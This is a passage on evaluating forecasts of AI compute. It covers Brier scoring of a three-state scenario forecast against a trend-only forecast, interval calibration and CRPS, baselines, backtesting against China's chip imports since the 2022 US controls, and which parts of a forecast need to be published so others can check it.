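The Brier score is a common way to score probabilities. It is the sum, across all possible states, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the state happened, 0 if not). A lower score is better. The table compares the three-state forecast with one that gives the trend a 100% chance.

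| What happens | Three-state forecast | Trend only |
|---|---|---|
| No shock | 0.105 | 0 |
| Tighter policy | 1.205 | 2 |
| Supply shock | 1.505 | 2 |
| Average, if the 75/20/5 probabilities are right | 0.395 | 0.5 |

The trend forecaster does better three times out of four but worse on average, so one three-year forecast can't show which method is better. Forecasters need many results, which they could get by predicting each year's compute in ten countries for five years. Even those 50 results would not be fully independent, because one war would affect most of them.

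The simplest test of forecasts of the amount of compute is whether about nine in ten outcomes fall inside the 90% intervals. The continuous ranked probability score also accounts for the width of the intervals. It measures how far the forecast distribution lies from the actual value, and for a single-number forecast it equals the absolute error. Results on either test mean little without a baseline, and the natural one is a plain extrapolation from the same date.

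The baseline, the probabilities and the policy effects each need their own score, because errors in one can cancel errors in another. Separate scores would have shown that the Boston Consulting Group's 2020 error lay mostly in the baseline. Forecasters can score a policy effect only for the political scenario that occurred.

Forecasters can begin testing their models against past data before 2029. Moore and colleagues ran their model 20,000 times from a 2013 starting point, with different settings, and gave more weight to settings whose results came close to actual public opinion and carbon prices from 2014 to 2020. A compute forecaster could start a model in October 2022, when the United States introduced its chip controls, and test which assumptions reproduce China's later imports and Huawei's output. That record is short, however, and Moore and colleagues could learn little about how political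 institutions respond even from seven years of data.

Other people can check a forecast only if the forecaster publishes enough of it:

- the test for each state and the source that will decide whether it happened
- every probability and effect, with its date and who supplied it
- the baseline, with the version of the data, since researchers revise estimates of chip stocks
- the code and the simulated paths, so that others can change an assumption and run it again
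- the forecaster's funding and any position on the policies in the model

Bertram and colleagues set a useful example by putting their scenario data on a website where anyone can download it. Sarma and colleagues want independent teams to attack the main assumptions of influential AI forecasts, and want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose future they predict. Old versions of a forecast should stay online so that readers can see how quickly the forecasters corrected their mistakes.
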